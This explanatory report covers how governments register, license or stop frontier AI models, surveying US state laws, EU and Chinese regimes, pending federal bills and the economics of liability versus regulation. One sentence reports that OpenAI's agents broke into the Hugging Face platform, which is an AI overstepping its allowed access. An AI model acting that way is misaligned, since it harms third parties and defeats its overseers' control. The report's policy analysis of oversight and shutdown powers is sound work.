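# Designing bodies that register or license advanced AI models

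## What registration and licensing bodies do, and which ones exist

A registration body for advanced AI is a public office that keeps an official list of the companies building the most capable models, while a licensing body decides whether those companies may train or release a model. Governments already register new companies and require banks and nuclear plants to get a license before they open. For AI, such offices are few and recent. China has operated a filing system since 2023, the European Commission has taken notifications from developers since 2025, and New York will open a small register on January 1, 2027. The United States has no federal statute on the subject, only a voluntary scheme and a growing number of bills.

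Outside China, the rules mostly apply to *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators set a *compute threshold*, the number of training operations above which the law covers a model. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, New York and California both chose 10^26 operations. A company that trains such a model is a *frontier developer*, and both states put heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

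### Six instruments and one invented developer

Suppose a company called Pellworth earns $800 million a year and has just trained its first model above the threshold. Officials could respond in six ways, which people often confuse in public debate.

The mildest arrangement is a *register*, an official list on which Pellworth must enter itself. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) does this through a *disclosure statement*, in which a large developer gives its names and addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Pellworth renews the statement every two years or when its ownership changes. The registrar does not approve the model or judge whether it is safe, and Pellworth can carry on working the day it files.

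A *duty to notify* legally requires a developer to report certain events, such as a *critical safety incident*. The standard examples of these incidents are loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. New York allows 72 hours for the report and California allows 15 days. But in New York, theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if an intruder copied Pellworth's weights, the company might not have to report it to the state. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, the theft alone would be enough to require a report.

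A *license* is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as training or releasing a model. Under a licensing system, Pellworth applies, reviewers examine the model, and Pellworth cannot release it until they approve it. They may refuse or attach conditions. If Pellworth later makes a *substantial modification*, a change large enough to require a new filing or review, it may have to apply again. No American AI law requires a developer to wait for this kind of approval. Because reviewers can refuse, people also worry about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates instead of the public interest, in a lasting way.

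*Rulemaking* means writing general rules that bind every developer. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and then issues the final text, so Pellworth can comment on a rule but can't veto it. New York's new office can add reporting requirements this way, and Pellworth may therefore have to file more paperwork without the legislature voting again.

An *administrative order* applies to Pellworth alone. A *corrective order* requires it to fix a named deficiency by a given date. An *emergency order* temporarily stops or restricts a model because officials think serious harm is imminent. With either a corrective or an emergency order, the agency acts first and Pellworth contests the order afterwards.

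The last type is *judicial enforcement*, in which a public lawyer or an injured person sues, and a court decides whether there was a breach and sets the remedy. The RAISE Act relies mostly on this type. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The office that receives the filings can impose only $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing.

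One quick way to classify a new proposal is by what it lets Pellworth do before the government responds. A register or a duty to notify lets Pellworth proceed, while a license makes it wait for approval. Orders and lawsuits bind it only after an official has acted. A bill's name is a less reliable guide. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, contains a good deal of licensing, but the government would license auditors rather than developers. These auditors, called *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), would be private firms that assess how a developer handles catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

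### From licensing proposals to disclosure laws

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Two months later, *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers of models around or above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, confidentially disclose to government each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The paper presented the registry as a first step that carried no other substantive requirements and could support licensing later.

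Their register had more force than that description suggests. Deploying or even using an unregistered model would have been unlawful, and the minimum penalty for deceptive disclosure was removal from the register. De-registration would therefore have taken a model off the market, just as revoking a license does. New York's disclosure statement isn't backed by a comparable penalty.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a bipartisan framework that proposed an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. It never became law. Another Senate bill from that Congress, available on GovInfo, would have established an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. By 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal had shifted their focus from licensing to testing. Their bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department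 run standardized and sometimes classified evaluations of advanced systems, starting within 90 days of enactment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The copy of the bill on Congress.wiki also requires the department's follow-up plan to include recommendations on several matters, including licensing.

States did pass lighter laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. California's SB 53 of September 2025 fits the pattern. It mainly requires each large developer to write, follow and publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in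 December 2025 and a final version, closer to California's law, in March 2026. Illinois then passed SB 315, which a legal digest on Mondaq describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that opposed any new federal body to write AI rules, according to Lennett (2026), *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. By early May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about cyberattacks, the same administration was considering requiring government clearance before release. Its chief economic adviser compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme. A draft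 would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its public release. The final order cut this to 30 days and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

The mood shifted again in the autumn, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. On November 18 California released recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists them among proposals not yet enacted. On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation that was close to Altman's initial position in 2023. It included independent testing and government authority to block models found unsafe, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for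 AI Slowdown* reported.

### The regimes that stand in December 2026

| Regime | Who must file | With whom | Is approval needed? | Who enforces | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers (disclosure statement, risk summaries); all frontier developers (incident reports) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Attorney general; the office itself for disclosure statements | January 1, 2027 |
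| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers (risk summaries); all frontier developers (incident reports) | Office of Emergency Services | No | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with a yearly independent audit | — | No | — | Enacted by August 2026; start date — |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | European Commission, through its AI Office | No | European Commission | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement powers August 2, 2026 |
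| China, generative AI filing | Providers of public services able to sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | In practice, yes | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | August 15, 2023 |
| United States, Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers may offer access before release | Federal agencies | No | Nobody | Signed June 2, 2026 |

The dashes in the Illinois row mark details to confirm in the enrolled act.

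China's system comes closest to a license. Formally, a provider only files its algorithm and a security assessment, but in practice it cannot open the service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. The requirement applies to public services regardless of training compute, so a modest chatbot may need to file while a very large model kept inside a laboratory may not. This makes the system a weak precedent for overseeing what developers do before release.

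Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must also report serious incidents, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes legal uncertainty about the scope of that duty.

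The American scheme is harder to classify than its row suggests. Officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, and participation is voluntary. Yet the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) claimed in August that the administration was "regularly preventing" frontier releases on unspecified criteria. ARI campaigns for a federal statute, so it has an interest in describing the scheme this way. If ARI is right, developers needed something like a license but didn't have the published criteria that normally come with one.

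### The pending federal bills

No federal bill to register or license frontier developers has become law. The furthest developed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

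The bill combines most of the instruments above. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would keep a public register, write rules and license the IVOs (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Large developers, those with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and revenue above $50 million, would have to register and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers, those with at least $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion, would also have to retain an IVO. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not impose new requirements for frontier transparency, auditing or incident reporting.

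The sponsors now disagree about that last clause. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand and displace only weaker ones. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

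On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of a forthcoming bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and states could go further. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name for a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

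The American AI Security Act is the bill closest to a license, though it gets less attention. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer may deploy if the government misses its deadline, whereas under an ordinary license the developer would have to wait for approval.

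Other bills would create powers to stop AI systems or their development. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a covered incident. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were still revising a 2023 safety bill in mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill, which would have outside evaluators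 register with the Commerce Department. The department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to order it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### The incoming Congress

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in a Congress with a different makeup. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more House seats against 173, and at 56 Senate seats against 44. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

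According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. If every Democrat voted in favor, sponsors would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. In September, Trump dismissed the AI companies' own calls for regulation, so a bill may well need enough votes for an override. Wiblin thinks that would be hard to achieve at today's level of concern without weakening the rules, and expects narrower measures such as incident reporting to have a better chance.

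## Deciding what to give to an agency and what to leave to the courts

An agency can step in before a model causes harm, while a court usually gets involved afterwards, when someone sues. The prospect of paying damages still gives companies a reason to be careful in advance. Lawmakers have had to choose between these routes for drugs, toxic waste and cars, and economists have studied the choice since the 1970s.

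The standard test for choosing between regulation and *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, comes from *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983). Shavell argued that the choice depends on whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. He thought that ordinary accidents should be left mainly to the courts, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

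### Shavell's test applied to frontier AI

Liability lets the company decide how careful to be, so it works best when the company understands the risk better than officials do. This is mostly true of frontier AI. Smith (2024) wrote in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that machine learning expertise was concentrated in industry and academia and lacking in the federal government. Officials who write detailed safety rules without that expertise may require the wrong precautions.

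But developers don't know everything about their own models either. Smith points out that even leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after training. The government also has information that companies lack. For example, the Energy Department controls nuclear weapons secrets, so it can better check whether a model can reveal them. This suggests leaving most engineering decisions to developers and having the government test for dangers that depend on secret information.

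Liability also works only if the company can pay for the damage. A large developer could cover $1 billion, the point at which state laws call a risk catastrophic, but a pandemic started with a model's help could cost far more than the developer is worth. The problem is worst for a small company with a powerful model. The civil penalties in New York's law apply only to large frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, so the companies that lawsuits deter least also face the weakest public enforcement.

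Some companies will never be sued, because harm may be difficult to trace to its source or may be spread over many people, as Shavell noted in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). If a criminal uses an AI model to write malware, the victims may never find out which model it was, and even if they do, a court may blame only the criminal. If an AI-assisted fraud takes $40 from each of its many victims, few are likely to hire a lawyer.

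The last consideration is administrative cost. For liability, Shavell includes lawyers' fees, the time of the people involved and the running of the courts. Most of these costs arise only after an accident, whereas an agency costs money every year even if nothing goes wrong. There are so few frontier developers, though, that the agency can be small. New York will charge the large developers for its new office.

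Whether to use an agency or the courts depends on the size of the harm. Courts are well suited to ordinary injuries, where the victim knows who is responsible and the developer can pay. When the harm could bankrupt the developer, lawsuits deter much less and the case for an agency is stronger.

### A worked example

Suppose Pellworth, the invented developer from the previous section, is worth $20 billion. Its new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $500 million precaution would eliminate the risk. The expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so society as a whole would gain if Pellworth spent the $500 million.

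But Pellworth itself would lose money by doing so. Victims could collect $20 billion at most, so the company's expected bill is 1% of that, or $200 million. If half of such suits fail, the expected bill falls to $100 million. A company that cared only about profit would accept that expected loss rather than spend $500 million.

In Shavell's model, the expected bill is

p × q × min(h, y)

where p is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that the company is sued and has to pay, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. Once the harm is larger than the company's assets, any further harm adds nothing to the bill, so Pellworth has the same incentive to prevent a $20 billion accident as one five times as large. If every suit succeeded, the company would have to be worth $50 billion before the precaution paid for itself. If half of them failed,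 it would have to be worth $100 billion.

A rule that required the precaution would solve this, but only if the regulator had judged the risk correctly. If the chance of disaster was actually 0.1%, the expected harm would be $100 million and the rule would waste $400 million. Shavell assumed that a regulator can't tell companies apart and has to set one standard, suited to the average company, so safer companies spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little. He concluded that regulation does better than liability if companies are similar, or if they could avoid paying for much of the harm they cause. An agency supervising only a handful of frontier developers could examine each one separately, which weakens the objection to a single standard.

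### Evidence from Poland and the Czech Republic

In his test, Shavell assumes that judges will do their jobs properly. In *Coase Versus the Coasians*, Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer (2001) examined what incentives judges and regulators have, and compared two countries that had regulated their stock markets very differently. The "Coasians" are followers of the economist Ronald Coase who prefer to rely on private contracts and courts.

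In their model, an official decides whether a suspect broke a rule. The official can investigate, which takes time and effort, or skip the investigation and either let everyone off or punish everyone. Judges and regulators both value deciding correctly, but a regulator's career may also benefit from each penalty. The table below applies their formulas to invented numbers. A correct decision is worth 10 points to the official, and 30% of suspects are guilty. The official picks the highest-scoring option, shown in bold.

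| Official | Career reward per penalty | Cost of investigating | Let everyone off | Investigate | Punish everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0 | 4 | **7** | 6 | 3 |
| Regulator | 4 | 4 | 7 | **7.2** | 7 |
| Overzealous regulator | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7.8 | **9** |
| Judge with easier access to facts | 0 | 2 | 7 | **8** | 3 |

The judge in the first row lets everyone off, because most suspects are innocent and investigating takes a lot of effort. A moderate career reward makes the regulator investigate, but a larger one makes the regulator punish suspects without investigating. A captured regulator, who loses by finding violations, would also let everyone off. In the last row, which is the most useful for AI, disclosure rules make the facts easier to obtain, so even a judge with no career interest in the outcome will investigate. A register and a duty to report incidents could therefore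 improve lawsuits as well as agency enforcement.

Poland and the Czech Republic both left communism in 1989, reformed quickly and had courts of similar quality, scoring 2.92 and 2.93 out of 6 in a 1996 survey on the fair administration of justice. Poland set up an independent Securities Commission, which licensed brokers and investment advisers and could discipline them without going to court first. A broker who disagreed had to appeal, so court delays fell on the broker. Polish companies had to report financial information every month, and large shareholders had to disclose their stakes. The Czech government, which was much more skeptical of regulation, left supervision to an office in the finance ministry and required companies to report only once a year.

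Between 1991 and 1998, 136 private companies sold shares to the public for the first time in Warsaw, not counting privatizations, and none did so in Prague. Czech insiders stripped assets from companies so often that the practice got its own name, tunneling. The number of companies on Prague's main market fell from 62 in 1995 to 10 in 1998. In Poland, the regulator revoked the brokerage license of Bank Slaski, one of the largest banks, for favoring insiders in a share sale, even though the finance ministry objected. Glaeser and colleagues also looked at Hungary, which regulated more than the Czech Republic and less than Poland. Five new private companies had listed there by 1998.

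Glaeser and colleagues admit that "we only have one comparison," and there are other possible explanations. Mass privatization had put well over a thousand Czech companies on the market, and most of them barely traded. They reply that a small number of investment funds did much of the tunneling, and that a regulator could have supervised those funds cheaply. Poland also had somewhat stronger shareholder rights and faster growth. The Czech market was still ahead by one measure in 1998, when it was worth 24% of GDP against 14% in Poland.

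The study is also less relevant to the choice between agencies and courts than its title suggests. The Czech Republic had a regulator too, so the comparison is largely between a strong regulator and a weak one. Poland also had stricter rules and more disclosure, along with a more independent regulator, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. The study's model concerns judges who investigate cases themselves, as they do in much of Europe, while American judges rely on the two sides to bring evidence. The study still supports giving an agency the power to gather facts and act on them where courts are slow or lack expertise. It's weaker evidence for taking cases away from courts that work well.

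### The case for relying on lawsuits

The law professor Gabriel Weil made a detailed case for liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that developers are best placed to find ways to make models safer, and will look for them if they expect to pay for the damage their models cause. A regulator can only require precautions it already knows about.

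But Weil thinks existing law is too weak to have this effect. In an ordinary *negligence* case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe. He wants courts to treat developing such models as abnormally dangerous, as they already treat blasting with explosives. The developer would then have to pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

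Weil also addresses disasters that no company could pay for. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add *punitive damages*, an award on top of the victim's losses, to reflect the larger risk the developer took. Suppose the flaw behind Pellworth's 1% risk of catastrophe also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident, for which a court would award $5 billion. Pellworth's expected bill is 20% of that, or $1 billion, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. Pellworth could afford the award, and the $500 million precaution would now be worth buying. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

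Courts can use punitive damages to penalize the risk of a catastrophe only if a minor accident comes first, and some flaws may show up only in a catastrophe. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. The Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's losses. If Pellworth's minor accident cost $50 million, a $5 billion award would be 100 times the loss. That limit comes from the Constitution, so a statute could not simply remove it.

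### Using both

Governments often use both an agency and the courts. A drug company has to test a new drug before selling it, and patients can still sue if it injures them. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that using both can make sense even when companies can pay damages and are always sued for the harm they cause, because a company doesn't know in advance how much care a court will demand.

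If Pellworth knew that a court would require $500 million of testing, it would have a good reason to spend that amount, because it would then owe nothing. If the court might instead require anything from $100 million to $900 million, with every amount equally likely, each extra $100 million of testing would improve Pellworth's chance of winning by only 12.5 percentage points, so the company may decide to spend less. Kolstad and colleagues found that great uncertainty leads companies to take too little care, while slight uncertainty can lead them to take too much, since they spend a bit extra to be sure of meeting the standard. They expected great uncertainty with new technologies such as genetic engineering. The uncertainty is probably great for frontier AI too, because courts have few precedents for what counts as reasonable testing.

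A minimum standard reduces the uncertainty. If an agency requires at least $300 million of testing, Pellworth knows that no court will accept less, so it spends more than it otherwise would. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that the minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit will lead companies to make up the difference. This depends on courts continuing to hear claims against companies that followed the rules. If a law gave those companies immunity, they would have little reason to do more than the minimum.

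Shavell also found that the standard should usually be lower when companies also face liability. But when a company could avoid paying most of the damages, the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing, and the standard alone has to ensure enough care. Kolstad and colleagues left bankruptcy out of their model, so their advice to set a low minimum doesn't cover a case like Pellworth's $100 billion risk. For catastrophic harms, the agency should require the level of care it wants. For smaller harms, it can require less and leave more to the courts.

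### How AI laws have divided the work

California's lawmakers faced this choice in 2024. The original version of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to receive developers' safety certifications and incident reports and issue guidance. The attorney general could have sought penalties from developers that broke the safety rules, even if no harm had yet occurred. Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop the division and focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes.

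In August 2024 the Assembly removed the division and left a board with narrower duties. It also largely limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the next month.

Under SB 53, California's 2025 AI law, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The law avoids some problems with ordinary lawsuits because a large developer breaks it by failing to follow its own published safety plan. The attorney general doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe or trace an injury to a model. But someone still has to discover the breach, and the attorney general's lawyers have many other laws to enforce. Letting the developer write its own plan also makes use of its knowledge, but lets it decide much of what a court can hold it to.

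New York's RAISE Act gives an agency more to do. The new office will review risk assessments and can pass incident reports to the attorney general. In the Polish study's terms, this makes it easier for a public lawyer to obtain facts, but the lawyer still has to persuade a judge. The Act also bars all frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but Davis Polk notes that it provides no way to enforce this.

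The draft that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 would use both routes. Developers would have a *duty of care* to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. These terms come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources. The senators had not published a text by September 14 and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

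The power to block a model would address harms that a developer could never pay for. The duty of care could cover risks that officials had missed, but its effectiveness would depend largely on who could sue over a breach. It would also leave developers unsure what a court will require, the problem Kolstad and colleagues described. Officials could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the standards they use to decide whether a model is unsafe.

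### Fines without a jury

An agency that finds a violation will often want to fine the company. The Seventh Amendment restricts federal agencies' power to do this because it protects the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its internal proceedings. The Court reasoned that courts of law have traditionally imposed fines meant to punish, and that securities fraud closely resembles a much older type of fraud lawsuit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the decision could cast doubt on more than 200 statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

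The Supreme Court returned to the right to a jury in *FCC v. AT&T*, ruling 8–1 on June 4, 2026 that the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) procedure for imposing fines did not violate it. The FCC had fined four phone companies in 2024 over their handling of customers' location data. The fines included about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. The companies paid and then challenged the fines, and the appeals courts disagreed on the jury question.

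The ruling depended on how little an FCC fine does by itself. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue. If it sues, it has to prove the whole case again, and the company can have a jury decide. Until a court orders payment, no interest builds up, there is no penalty for refusing, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) stresses that the Court upheld the system entirely because of these limits. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the jury analysis but dissented because the companies had paid believing they had to, and he would have refunded them.

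A federal AI agency could use the same procedure. It could investigate a developer, hear its side and announce a fine, then leave collection to a trial. The Congressional Research Service thinks companies may now be more willing to refuse payment and wait for a lawsuit. The Justice Department might also decline to bring one, since it has limited resources and its own priorities. Congress could avoid that problem by allowing the agency to bring its own cases. Or it could let the developer choose at the start between an agency hearing and a federal court. The Congressional Research Service sees some support for that option in the AT&T decision, though the Court didn't rule on it directly.

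Both cases concern fines. Courts have historically issued injunctions and other non-monetary orders without a jury, so the Seventh Amendment is less of an obstacle to an order that makes a developer fix a problem or delay a release. Congress could let an agency act quickly to stop a dangerous model and leave the punishment to a slower process in court. The Seventh Amendment doesn't apply to state proceedings, so it won't stop New York's office from fining developers that fail to file, although state constitutions have their own jury guarantees.

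## Choosing between a register, a license and a power to stop

Once lawmakers have made an agency responsible for harms that no company could pay for, they have to decide what powers to give it. A register, a license and a power to stop a model already in use differ in what they let officials learn and prevent, what they cost, and what they need in order to work.

| | Register | License before training or release | Power to stop |
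|---|---|---|---|
| What officials learn | Who the developers are, plus whatever else the form asks for | Test results and safety plans for each model, before the public can use it | Little by itself; officials depend on incident reports and tips |
| What they can prevent | Nothing directly | Training or release of a model that fails the review | Further harm, if they act in time |
| What it costs | Paperwork and a small office | Delay for every model, including safe ones, and a large expert staff | Little in a normal year, but a great deal if officials stop a safe model |
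| What it needs to work | A clear rule on who must file | A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones | Early warning, and a model that the developer still controls |

### What a register adds

A register costs little to run because officials don't have to judge whether a model is safe. Its force depends on the consequences for companies that don't register. Under the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, a large developer would need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, according to the bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website. The fine for operating without one would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would barely notice a fine of that size, which is about 0.1% of its annual AI spending. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which is a more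 serious threat.

The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials can't learn from it what a model can do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warns that a rule may not match the harm it is meant to address. A bare list of companies has this problem because it helps officials know whom to call after an incident but won't stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

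The national registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed would also have collected technical details of each model. The FRONTIER Act leaves such information to separate reports. In one of these, normally due every three months, a large developer summarizes the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Officials would learn much more from these summaries than from the register if they had the expertise to understand them.

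### The argument over licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known papers to raise licensing, is cautious about it. The paper argues that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and models can spread quickly. It calls for safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that officials can see what companies are building. To enforce the standards, it considers voluntary certification, a regulator that could penalize violations, and licenses for releasing models and possibly for developing them.

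A license is little use until the standards exist for reviewers to apply. Even then, the unpredictability of advanced models, which is a reason to license them, means a reviewer may miss a model's dangerous abilities and approve it by mistake. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when they learned something important after release.

People often compare AI licensing to the approval of new drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They thought simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable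 odds on the harms, risks can spread from one system to another, and several companies may share the work of building and running a model. They suggested that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

The product is hard to define. Suppose officials approve a model from Pellworth, the invented developer, in March. In April Pellworth connects the model to a web browser, and in May it gives the model ten times as long to work on each question. The weights haven't changed, but the system can now do things that nobody tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a drug already on the market doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a bank's products can. They think AI is more like banking.

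Drug-style approval would therefore work best for narrow questions about a fixed version of a model. For example, officials could test whether the model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen. Certifying that the model is safe in general would be much harder.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that governments can't keep powerful models in a few hands for long because training keeps getting cheaper. They favored strengthening society's defenses against misuse instead.

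Licensing probably can't keep an ability rare forever. But the newest models still cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, so licensing could delay the spread of a new ability until other developers catch up. The delay would achieve little unless people used it to prepare. If officials held back a model with exceptional hacking skills for six months, for example, software companies could use that time to fix the flaws it had found.

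### ControlAI's three licenses

The advocacy group ControlAI proposes a much more extensive system in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, along with a plan for reducing risks and a procedure for shutting down dangerous systems. Data centers and cloud companies above a certain computing speed would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application license stating the application's purpose and sector.

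The compute license addresses a weakness of the other proposals, which rely on developers to come forward. A cloud company would notice a customer renting enough chips for a large training run. But ControlAI sets the threshold at 10^17 operations per second, and a data center running at that speed would need a little over three years to reach 10^25 operations. The license would therefore cover many facilities that are too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. However, a low threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid notice by splitting the work between sites.

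The application license would affect the most people. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications substantially similar to ones already licensed, as long as they don't make the model significantly more capable. New kinds of applications would still have to wait for approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticized a failed Texas bill, HB 1709, for regulating AI by its use. By their reading, a small business could have needed a risk plan and an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the ad. ControlAI's application license could create a similar burden for companies that do no frontier development.

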